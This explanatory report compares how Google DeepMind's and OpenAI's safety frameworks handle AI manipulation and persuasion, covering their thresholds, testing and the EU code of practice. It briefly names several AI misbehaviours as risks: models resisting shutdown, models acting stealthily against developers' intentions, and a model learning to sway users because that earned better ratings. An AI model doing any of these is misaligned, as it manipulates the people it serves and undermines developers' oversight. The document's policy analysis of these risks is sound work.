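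Google DeepMind (2025) added manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. The new category covers models that people could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes situations, according to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025). Version 3.1 of the *Frontier Safety Framework* (Google DeepMind, 2026), published in April, keeps manipulation as one of three kinds of misuse, alongside cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The company tests new frontier models before release. If one reaches the critical level for manipulation, the company can release it only after judging that safeguards have reduced the risk to an acceptable level.

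Version 3.1 also introduced a lower warning level for some risks, but not for manipulation. King (2026) describes the critical level for manipulation as exploratory in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, a Google DeepMind post about the tests with 10,101 people. She also cautions that behaviour in a controlled experiment doesn't necessarily predict behaviour in the real world.

The framework treats manipulation as misuse, so it mainly covers people who use a model to manipulate others. It doesn't clearly cover a model that learned to influence its users because doing so earned better ratings, since nobody would be misusing that model. A separate section addresses models that act against their developers' intentions, but its levels concern stealth and AI research rather than influence on users.

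Google DeepMind also considers what other publicly available models can do. If a competitor's model is equally capable and has few safeguards, the company may decide that releasing its own adds little risk. Several companies could each reason this way while the total amount of AI persuasion grew. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review, describes the update as an improvement but says the framework still relies on the company's own judgement, with limited external accountability.

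OpenAI took the opposite course. Its first Preparedness Framework, in 2023, listed persuasion as one of four risks to track, but *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) removed it. The company said it would instead address persuasion through its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, by restricting the use of its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and by investigating misuse. The updated framework prioritizes risks that are, among other things, measurable, severe, and either instantaneous or irremediable. A gradual shift in the opinions of millions of people might never count as instantaneous, and it would be hard to tell whether anyone could reverse it.

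OpenAI is changing both parts of this approach. In August 2026, it said it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework as its models approached or crossed thresholds in the existing version, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. On 29 October, it reorganised the Model Spec around five values, including human agency. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that, under the new text, models should help users make their own decisions and pursue their own goals, though OpenAI said its current models don't yet fully reflect it.

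A rule like this covers ordinary conversations that would never reach Google DeepMind's threshold for severe harm. But checking that a model follows the rule doesn't show whether users' decisions are still their own. In Google DeepMind's tests on policy questions, the model influenced opinions about as much when it used far fewer manipulative tactics. To find out how much a model changes people's minds, developers have to study its users as well as its replies.

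Both companies have, however, signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, which lists harmful manipulation among the risks that developers of the most powerful models should assess. OpenAI has therefore agreed to assess a risk that it removed from its own framework.
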